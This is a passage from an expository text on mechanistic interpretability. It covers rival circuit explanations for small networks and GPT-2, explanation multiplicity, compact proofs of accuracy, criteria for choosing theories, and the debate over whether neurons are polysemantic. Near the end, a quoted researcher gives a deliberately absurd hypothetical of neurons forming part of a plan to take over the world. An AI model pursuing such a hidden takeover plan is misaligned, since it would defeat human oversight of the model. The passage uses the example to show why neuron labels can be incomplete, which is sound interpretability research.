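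Large language models are far bigger than these networks and do far more tasks, so it is hard to say whether size or the number of tasks would matter more. Méloux and colleagues tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these. But the part they searched was still tiny, with at most three neurons per layer. They accept that large models may behave differently but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

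### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Researchers have also reached conflicting explanations without searching for them, in work on small networks trained on permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Given two permutations, the network has to identify the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, which together form what mathematicians call a group.

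In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks using matrices, which are grids of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying the two permutations in turn. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and outputs the permutation whose matrix matches the product.

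*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. It found that each neuron sorts permutations into classes called cosets. In the simplest case, the classes are even and odd permutations, which take an even or odd number of swaps. One neuron receives +1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse for the second permutation. It adds these numbers and turns negative totals into 0, so it is active only when the first permutation is even and the second is odd. The combined permutation must then be odd. Other neurons help rule out classes such as "all permutations that move object 1 to position 5", and together the neurons leave only the right answer.

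Stander and colleagues had good evidence for the coset account. More than 99% of the neurons sorted permutations into classes at least to some degree, and deleting the exceptions left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks trained on five objects. They also predicted the results of several interventions. For example, they expected that reversing the sign of what a neuron receives from one permutation would ruin the network's accuracy, and that reversing both signs would not reduce it. Accuracy was 0% after the first change and 100% after the second. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted theirs too, and they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of even and odd, where each matrix is a single number.

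Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, confirmed what both groups had observed. Each neuron used a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai's group had said, and also sorted permutations into cosets. The conflict was about how the neurons worked together, which neither account fully explained. The matrix account didn't explain how the neurons carried out the multiplication, and the coset account left many of the weights undetermined. Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern, in which each representation rearranges a small set of learned vectors (lists of numbers). Any neuron with both of the properties observed earlier must fit this pattern.

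To test their explanation, they turned it into a proof about the network's accuracy, a method introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Anyone can prove how accurate one of these networks is by running it on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but that takes no understanding. A good explanation should provide a shortcut, which works roughly as follows:

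1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to every wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the margin is greater than this limit, the real network must also give the right answer.

A bad explanation can weaken a guarantee made this way, but it can't make the guarantee false. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used their explanation to guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for every network.

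The new explanation also showed why networks learn one irreducible representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

Interventions had done less to settle the dispute. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed was only weak evidence for it. With proofs, a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof is weak evidence against it, because someone may have translated the explanation badly.

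The dispute is only partly settled, because the new explanation gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks. Many of these turned out to depart from the proposed pattern, so the failed proofs were a correct sign that the researchers didn't understand those networks. More recently, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that in an idealised form of training, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation. This supports something Chughtai's group observed, but not their claim about matrix multiplication.

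### One network, thousands of analyses

The researchers in that dispute studied the same kind of network and interpreted it differently. Running the same software with different settings can also produce conflicting results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

The study varied seven choices, including how to ablate parts, how to score a circuit and which sentences to use. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold. A fixed program classified each circuit by whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it had few, a moderate number or many parts. It then wrote the result as a short claim of the kind a company might include in its technical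 documentation for a regulator.

The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depended on many parts, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depended on a few parts, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. The most influential single choice was how to score circuits, but even with agreement on that, 59.4% of pairs would still have differed.

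Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, the claims differed in 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits. The discovered circuits were therefore more stable and did contain information about the network. Without this control for size, random circuits appeared more stable, because large random circuits include every component and all lead to the same claim.

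The early-layer and late-layer claims, which Mahale regards as contradictory, could describe different parts of one mechanism. They would contradict each other if each were a complete account. But in the circuit that Wang's group found for this task, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name, so different settings might identify different steps. A regulator who received only one of the claims would still be misled.

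Larger circuits were also more accurate, with accuracy rising from 51%, roughly chance for a choice between two names, to 95%. A third of the circuits had only ten connections. Some of the disagreement is therefore between poor explanations rather than rivals that pass a demanding test. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on a small Pythia model but had not yet run it.

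Circuits can also look different without describing different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. In this task, the model reads A B C D and later A B C, and should then produce D. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one group of words also helped with the other groups. In four of the five models, a core of connections shared across most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

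Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable and found that they weren't. Two circuits succeeded on the same sentences hardly more often than their overall accuracy would predict. This result is compatible with that of Bayat Makou and colleagues because they changed only the words, while Mahale changed the method. Researchers who get two different circuits should therefore test each one on the other's inputs before deciding that the circuits conflict.

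### Does it matter, if both explanations work?

Pragmatists would accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. This attitude is sensible for the two versions of classical mechanics. They give the same predictions for every experiment, so physicists can use whichever makes a calculation easier.

Rival explanations of a network usually give the same predictions only for experiments that someone has already run. Suppose one researcher explains GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" by the name mover heads, and another also includes the backup heads. Both explanations predict the model's ordinary outputs. But ablating the name movers, as the first explanation suggests, won't stop the behaviour, because the backup heads take over. Pragmatists therefore have to say which predictions and interventions they care about, and check that the rival explanations give the same answers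 for those.

### Stricter tests and independent methods

If people need to know which explanation is right, they can demand stricter tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends restricting what counts as an explanation when the allowed explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the data. It also recommends trying more varied interventions when several parts of a network could each produce the behaviour.

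Adding tests can rule out explanations but may still leave more than one. Interchange interventions can't narrow the set to one if researchers allow unrestricted alignment maps, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in Méloux's networks. Proofs of accuracy are a much more demanding test, but so far researchers have used them on small networks with artificial tasks. The study that introduced the method found that small errors with no pattern add up and make it hard to keep the proofs short.

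Agreement between methods can also help, provided the methods are independent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard compared several variants of a popular circuit-finding method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. On one task in a Llama model with about a billion weights, one variant's circuit overlapped by 7% with the typical circuit. Since such closely related methods can disagree, agreement between quite different ones would be stronger evidence.

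Even when two methods agree, they might do so only because both identify components that the network needs for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and a reasoning benchmark called ARC. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks. Researchers who want to show that two methods agree about a mechanism should therefore check that each method gives different answers for different tasks.

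*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field also needs a better way to compare studies. It cites the dispute about permutations and proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms, which researchers could use to develop shared guidelines. Such a platform would have made the conflict easier to notice, but resolving it still required a new explanation.

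### Explanations with error bars

Scientists normally report how uncertain their measurements are, and some researchers think that people who explain networks should do the same. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis at the time found brain activity that seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. Methods for explaining networks can produce similar errors, as the alignment maps did with untrained Pythia models.

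The proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate. Researchers would first choose the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e would then be

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where q is a question, such as what would happen if a certain activation were 0, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. If one explanation has the lowest error, the data can in principle identify it. If several tie, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find. They should also apply the method to comparison networks, such as ones with random weights. With 20 of these, a result better than all of them would have a probability of at most 1/21, or just under 5%, if the trained network were no different from the others.

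To test how stable circuits are, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of examples from the original data, with some examples repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit using each set. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, about what two circuits with 100 connections each would score if they shared 72. Circuits were less stable in the billion-weight Llama models than in GPT-2 small. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8.

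Error bars would make many overconfident claims easier to spot, but Méloux and colleagues warn that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good. A method may give different circuits because it has too few examples or uses rough approximations, and more data or a better method could fix that. Neither would have helped with the exclusive-or network, because the researchers had already tested every circuit on a task with four basic inputs, and 85 were still perfect. A method can also be stable and wrong if it makes the same mistake on every sample.

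### Several mechanisms at once

Some of these ties may be real features of the network. Each of the 85 exclusive-or circuits computed the right answer on its own, so each was sufficient. They conflict only if someone calls one of them *the* circuit. GPT-2 small's backup heads are a similar case.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain simplifying assumptions, if two sets of connections have little overlap but contribute almost the same amounts to the output, each set provides an accurate circuit for the same task. The theorem doesn't establish how often real networks contain two such sets.

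Researchers can look for backup circuits by removing a circuit and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that process whether something is alive. In all four models studied, the second search found no strong, compact backup, though it could have missed a backup spread over many connections. So a network isn't necessarily redundant when two methods find different circuits.

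Redundancy also can't explain conflicts about what the same parts do. In the exclusive-or network, the hundreds of readings of each circuit all described the same neurons, as did the coset and matrix accounts of the permutation networks. Removing those neurons would show that they matter, which neither side disputed. To choose between such accounts, researchers need to find something the neurons would do under one account but not the other.

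## Which qualities should decide between rival explanations?

When rival explanations pass the same tests, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or covers more. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn lists five qualities of a good theory. It should agree with observations (accuracy), contradict neither itself nor accepted theories in related fields (consistency), and apply well beyond the facts that prompted it (scope). It should also bring order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected (simplicity) and lead to new discoveries (fruitfulness).

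Kuhn thought that scientists could accept all five criteria and still reasonably disagree about a theory, because the criteria are imprecise. For example, the oxygen theory of burning explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which facts mattered more.

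The criteria can also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy's astronomy over Copernicus's, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps depended on a stationary earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but only in that he needed one circle per planet, rather than Ptolemy's two, to account for the rough features of planetary motion. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Accuracy favoured neither until Kepler revised the Copernican system, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death.

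In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey objects that Kuhn gives no grounding for his criteria, and argues that a criterion should be a reliable means of reaching the truth. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling Kuhn's criteria "values", because people can choose their values freely. Both objections raise the question of which criteria are signs of truth and which are only convenient.

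### Signs of truth

Accuracy and internal consistency are easy to justify as criteria, because an explanation that mispredicts a network must be wrong somewhere and a contradiction can't be true. Consistency with accepted theories is only as reliable a guide as those theories are, and in Copernicus's time it favored the mistaken view that the Sun orbits the Earth.

Scope is less straightforward, because a broader claim has more ways to be false. "All language models add by two parallel paths" can't be more probable than the same claim about Claude alone. Breadth becomes evidence only when someone tests the extra predictions and they succeed. Fruitfulness also becomes evidence only when a theory's new predictions succeed. General relativity predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, and observations during an eclipse in 1919 confirmed it. That was good evidence because the observations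 could have refuted the theory. Giving researchers ideas for experiments makes a theory useful, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true, because false theories can do that too.

Simplicity has obvious practical appeal, but Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, finds it puzzling how it can be a guide to truth. The biologist Francis Crick, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, thought Occam's razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in empirical theories and finds that none extends naturally to two well-known philosophical disputes. This suggests that whether simplicity is evidence for a theory depends on the subject.

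Whether simplicity should decide between explanations of a neural network probably depends on what training tends to produce. Claude adds numbers using two parallel paths, although carrying the 1 is arguably simpler. In the permutation networks, however, Wu and colleagues found that the smaller the circuit a representation needed, the more often networks learned it. That is a good reason to expect a small circuit in another network of that kind.

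Bas van Fraassen raised a more general doubt. Even if all these qualities were signs of truth, choosing the best available explanation would lead to the truth only if the true explanation were among the candidates. The realist Stathis Psillos challenged him to show that the truth is more likely to be missing than present. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, answer that the burden is on people who trust the best explanation to give a reason for thinking the truth is included. Psillos's reason is that scientists can draw on background knowledge when they form hypotheses.

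That reply is stronger for chemistry than for mechanistic interpretability, which has little established theory to draw on. The two original accounts of the permutation networks both left out how the neurons worked together, so choosing the better of the two would not have given the right answer. Interpretability researchers do have one advantage over chemists because they can search a tiny network for every explanation of a given type, though the true explanation may be of another type.

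### Turning the qualities into formulas

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a framework for comparing explanations of neural networks. They count a quality as a virtue only if it reliably indicates truth, and they draw on four traditions. The first, Bayesian, breaks down how probable an explanation makes the data, and the second comes from Kuhn. The third combines Karl Popper's demand for testable predictions with the physicist David Deutsch's demand that explanations be hard to vary. The fourth, from Hempel and Oppenheim, favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

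For an explanation E and observations x, made up of x₁ to xₙ, four of their measures are:

accuracy = P(x | E)

co-explanation = log₂ [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

description length = |E|_B

hard-to-vary score = log₂ P(x | E) − k(E)

Co-explanation measures how much better the explanation E predicts the observations together than one at a time. The description length is the number of bits needed to write E down for someone who already knows the background theory B, and k is some measure of complexity. Fruitfulness has the same formula as accuracy but uses data that nobody had when they devised E.

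Suppose two features in a network are each active on half of all inputs, and on every input a researcher checks, either both are active or neither is. If a common cause controls both features, each of these two outcomes has a probability of 1/2. If the features are independent, each outcome has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under both explanations, each feature's state on its own has a probability of 1/2, so the common cause has a co-explanation of log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit per input, and independence has 0. After ten inputs the difference is 10 bits, so the common cause makes the data 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. If the common cause takes 6 more bits to describe, it is still 4 bits ahead.

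Adding and subtracting bits in this way follows from Bayes' rule. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, show that the logarithm of an explanation's probability, given the data, is a sum of terms for how well it predicts each observation separately, for its co-explanation, and for qualities that don't depend on the data, such as simplicity. They suggest that conspiracy theorists give too much weight to co-explanation. A conspiracy theory connects many odd facts, but only by assuming an elaborate set of hidden causes.

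The co-explanation score also depends on how people record the data. Suppose the researcher records whether the first feature is active and whether the second agrees with it. Under the common-cause explanation, these observations have probabilities of 1/2 and 1, and the pair has a probability of 1/2, so co-explanation is now 0. The common-cause explanation still beats independence by 1 bit per input, but that bit now comes from predicting the separate observations. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point about doctors who record a patient's temperature and blood oxygen. Co-explanation alone therefore can't fairly compare two methods that describe a network with different features.

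Under the accuracy formula, an explanation that predicts a network's outputs with certainty gets an accuracy of 0 even if it is wrong only once in 1,000 predictions. To avoid this, the explanation has to include an estimate of its own error rate.

The framework also includes precision, which is high when an explanation makes narrow predictions. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that precision can be a vice, since the world is sometimes unpredictable. A narrow prediction is easier to refute than a vague one but isn't more likely to be true, so precision shouldn't count as a sign of truth until the prediction has passed a test.

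### Does the formula capture "hard to vary"?

Deutsch illustrates his idea with the seasons, an example that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter Persephone visits Hades. The myth implies that winter arrives everywhere at once, which is testable and false, since Australia has summer during the northern winter. But even before anyone knew about Australia, people could have replaced the characters or their motives without changing any prediction. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. Its details are hard to change without losing the prediction that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.

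Under the formula, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score, which isn't quite what Deutsch meant. The Demeter myth can pass this test even though it is easy to vary, because replacing Demeter with a goddess whose name is equally long leaves the score unchanged. Requiring every edit to lower the score would rule out the myth, but it would also rule out the axis explanation, which can be reworded without lowering its score. The formula would have to distinguish changes in what an explanation claims from changes in its wording.

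Larger edits cause a different problem. If we delete the gods and keep only "it gets cold once a year", the prediction stays the same and the description is much shorter. The score therefore favours a bare regularity, which doesn't explain why winter comes.

Accuracy minus complexity is a sensible measure of compression, and it penalises adding exceptions to save a failing explanation. But it doesn't show whether the predictions depend on each detail. A more direct test would be to change one claim at a time and count how many predictions fail. If researchers could replace "Texas" with "a southern state" in their account of the Dallas question and still correctly predict the result of every intervention, they would have no evidence for the more specific label.

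### What counts as simpler?

"Simpler" can mean several things. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, notes that the razor covers a variety of principles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

The number of features in an explanation and its description length in bits can rank explanations differently. An example comes from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with three features from a list of a million, and another uses five from a list of a thousand. Picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits, and one from a thousand about 10, so the first description uses fewer features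 but needs about 60 bits, while the second needs about 50, ignoring how strongly each feature is active. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching from the number of features to description length helped researchers choose the size of the list and avoid splitting features needlessly.

Comparing explanations by the length of the shortest program that can print each one can give yet another ranking. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, but a very short program can print it. No general method can find the shortest program for every explanation, and the length of that program depends on the programming language.

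The choice of language can even reverse a ranking. The previous chapter described two algorithms for exclusive-or:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

If the basic operations are "and", "or" and "not", the first takes four operations and the second takes five. If they are "or" and a single operation for "this and not that", the second takes three, but the first still takes four, because "A and B" has to be written as "A and not (A and not B)". We can't tell which set of operations to use by looking at the network, since one neuron can compute "A and B" as easily as "A and not B".

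### Turning an explanation into a proof

The proofs of accuracy described in the previous chapter offer a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head. Their explanation is that the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next one down, then copies whatever it attends to. They turned this explanation into proofs in four steps:

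1. Write a program that uses the explanation to calculate a guaranteed accuracy from a network's weights.
2. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, have the program assume whatever is worst for the network.
3. Prove that the result can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
4. Run the program on the actual weights. A record of this run completes the proof.

A good explanation should give a short proof, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and a tight one, whose guarantee is close to the true accuracy. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

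| What the proof checks | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups of such sequences, using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. The second relies on the fact that the head takes a weighted average of what it attends to, so a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on sequences that mix their numbers. The third also relies on the finding that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size, so the program can check many small numbers together by assuming the worst case for them.

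The method doesn't determine whether a guarantee of 95.3% with 34 million operations is better than one of 70.2% with 2 million. This is another case of Kuhn's problem of conflicting criteria. But an explanation is clearly better if it improves one measure without worsening the other. For example, the researchers knew that some parts of the calculation barely vary, so they could treat their average separately from the small variations. Without this step, the third proof would have guaranteed only 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

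The main obstacle is the worst-case assumption. The head's attention depends on the product of several grids of weights. Simplifying that product introduces only a small error. But if researchers simplify each grid separately and assume the errors combine as badly as possible, the estimated error becomes orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee is useless. In the real network the errors mostly don't combine this way, but nobody has a short explanation of why.

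### What followed from compact proofs

Those transformers only moved information between positions. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a layer that transforms information in place. Their networks add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, which means starting again from 0 after 58. Other researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked the description by running every input.

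Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, much as students do with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. For a possible answer c, the area is

(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. This is greatest when c is the correct answer. Since mathematicians know how to limit the error of such estimates, the researchers could bound the layer's error from its weights, without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. They counted a bound as meaningful if the error was less than 100% of the quantity being estimated, which is a low bar.

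People had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a more general method that starts from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. The method gives useful guarantees for some single layers, but not yet for a whole language model, even a small one that writes simple stories.

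The researchers could still trace part of the error to features that act on the same neuron. After they trained the crosscoder to reduce this overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the tested layer's performance, up from 10%. For language models, compact proofs are currently more useful for finding gaps in explanations than for guaranteeing performance.

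### Counting the cost of parts and connections

Gauderis and colleagues, who require an accurate account of each functional part of a network, also measure an explanation's complexity. They add up the bits needed to describe the parts and the connections between them. Their example is a classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection:

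- As a single block, it has 256 weights and 3 parts and connections, which takes 2,096 bits.
- Divided into parts that share some information, it has 208 weights and 10 parts and connections, which takes 1,824 bits.
- With animal and colour fully separated, it has 200 weights and 9 parts and connections, which takes 1,744 bits.

The last description is the shortest and the easiest to understand. Gauderis and colleagues say the exact bit counts matter less than which description is shorter, but the number of bits assigned to each part or connection can reverse that result. If each took 75 bits instead of 16, the single block would take 2,273 bits and the separated version 2,275. The separated version would still be shorter than the one with shared information, because it has fewer weights and connections.

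They also recognise that a shorter description may have parts that are harder to interpret. By their rule, a new way of dividing a network is better only if the bits it saves outweigh any added difficulty of interpretation. Researchers can count the bits saved but have no agreed way to measure the added difficulty.

### Which qualities do current methods neglect?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated grouping similar inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders, circuits, and compact proofs on a three-point scale. They concluded that researchers often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, unification and general laws. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. They rated compact proofs highly, and Jaburi had previously co-written the study that applied that approach to permutation networks.

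This assessment seems too harsh about simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves report that researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders mainly on accuracy and simplicity, and Wang's group required its circuit to be minimal. Researchers do value simplicity, but they haven't agreed on how to measure it.

The complaint about unification and co-explanation is fairer, at least for circuits, because researchers usually explain one task at a time. Some parts of networks serve many tasks, such as the induction heads that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. An explanation that identified such parts would account for several abilities at once. But a network may use separate mechanisms for tasks that look alike to people, and then a unified explanation would be false. Researchers should look for shared parts without treating their absence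 as a flaw in the explanation.

As for laws, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. But biologists explain a great deal without laws, as Machamer and colleagues pointed out, so a circuit can be a good explanation without citing any. A law would still help researchers predict what they will find in networks they haven't studied. The proof by He and colleagues about what neurons in permutation networks learn is a step toward such a law, but it covers only one family of tasks.

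## Can a network's workings be put into human concepts?

One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a polysemantic neuron, and it became the standard example. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated things more or less arbitrarily, and began studying features instead of individual neurons.

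In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence. He thinks the neuron responds to a pointed V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

### Is it really a V?

According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

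A label that someone thinks of while looking at a set of images will fit them, so those images can't also confirm it. The pool table and the bullet train are good evidence if the label led Cammarata to try them, but weaker evidence if they were among the images that suggested it.

Hindustan Times describes the neuron as one that identifies pointy objects. Many people would call a dobermann's muzzle and ears pointy, so someone who had only that description would probably have wrongly predicted that the neuron would respond to a dobermann. Perhaps a dobermann's face doesn't form the right kind of V, but anyone who says so has to define the right kind before looking at the next image. If the definition changes after every exception, the label is easy to vary and explains little.

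A revision of the essay on 30 October makes the claim less clear. Head Topics reports that, in the revised version, the neuron still detects cats and cars, and the V is the feature they have in common. A plain V drawn in thick lines should activate the neuron about as strongly as a cat's face does if the neuron simply detects Vs, but it could have a much weaker effect if the neuron detects cats and cars by their shape.

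To find out whether "V shape" is a discovery, researchers need images that fit either that label or a rival, such as "cat faces, fox faces or car fronts", but not both. They could use a chevron on a road sign, which has the shape without the animals or cars, and a cat with its ears under a hat or a car seen from the side, which has the object but perhaps not the shape. Almost every photograph contains a V somewhere, so people who haven't seen the neuron's activations should decide which images count as having the shape before anyone runs the network.

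Researchers should also check how easily people find a common theme where there isn't one. They could mix the images that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons and ask people, or an AI model, what the images share. If the answers are as convincing as those for a single neuron's images, a convincing answer is weak evidence that the theme is real. This control matters because features taken from networks with random weights can also score well on common automatic measures of interpretability.

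Finally, the label should fit what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Later neurons that respond to pool tables or bullet trains should draw on a V detector, and ablating it should harm recognition of pointed objects more than round ones. Cammarata applies the same kind of reasoning to a famous circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought this stored the car for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so there is no reason to think the network was storing anything there.

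Another of Cammarata's examples is more convincing than the V. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes his account of a neuron in a large language model that mostly responded to "pr" but also to some web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The strings looked like gibberish, but he decoded them and found "pr" words. Decoding follows a fixed rule, so a sceptic would get the same words, whereas two people can easily disagree about whether a face is V-shaped.

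### How many neurons have one meaning?

The essay mainly argues against superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons for its concepts puts unrelated ones in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. Cammarata thinks that a process he calls recursive generalization accounts for most of what looked like superposition. In this process, a neuron that first detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

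Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. People could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. He kept the size and training data the same, made design changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind, rather than mixing more unrelated things, as superposition predicts.

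He has only preliminary figures for language models. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

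Hindustan Times also reports a figure for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of them. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, too small to explain the rise. But the tools and the standard for a good interpretation have both changed since 2023, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. As *I Can See Everything* observes, the popular comparison between 1.7% and 90% has the same problem, and it also involves different models.

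Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

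The "do it yourself" neuron shows what they disagree about. Its history explains why its responses belong together. But someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would never have predicted that it responds to "do it yourself", and someone who wants to know what it contributes to a particular sentence still has to find out which branch is active. For that purpose, the neuron has more than one meaning. Cammarata says that not much depends on what counts as one thing, and that why things share a neuron matters more. This is reasonable for deciding whether neurons are worth studying, but people who use a label to predict a network's behaviour need to know everything the label leaves out.

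Nanda also worries that such explanations may be incomplete. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, he says that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. His reasoning is sound, because labels for single neurons don't determine what combinations of neurons do.

### Labels that machines write and score

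Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In the method OpenAI introduced in 2023, one model writes the label, and another tests it by predicting from the label alone how active the neuron will be on each word of new text.

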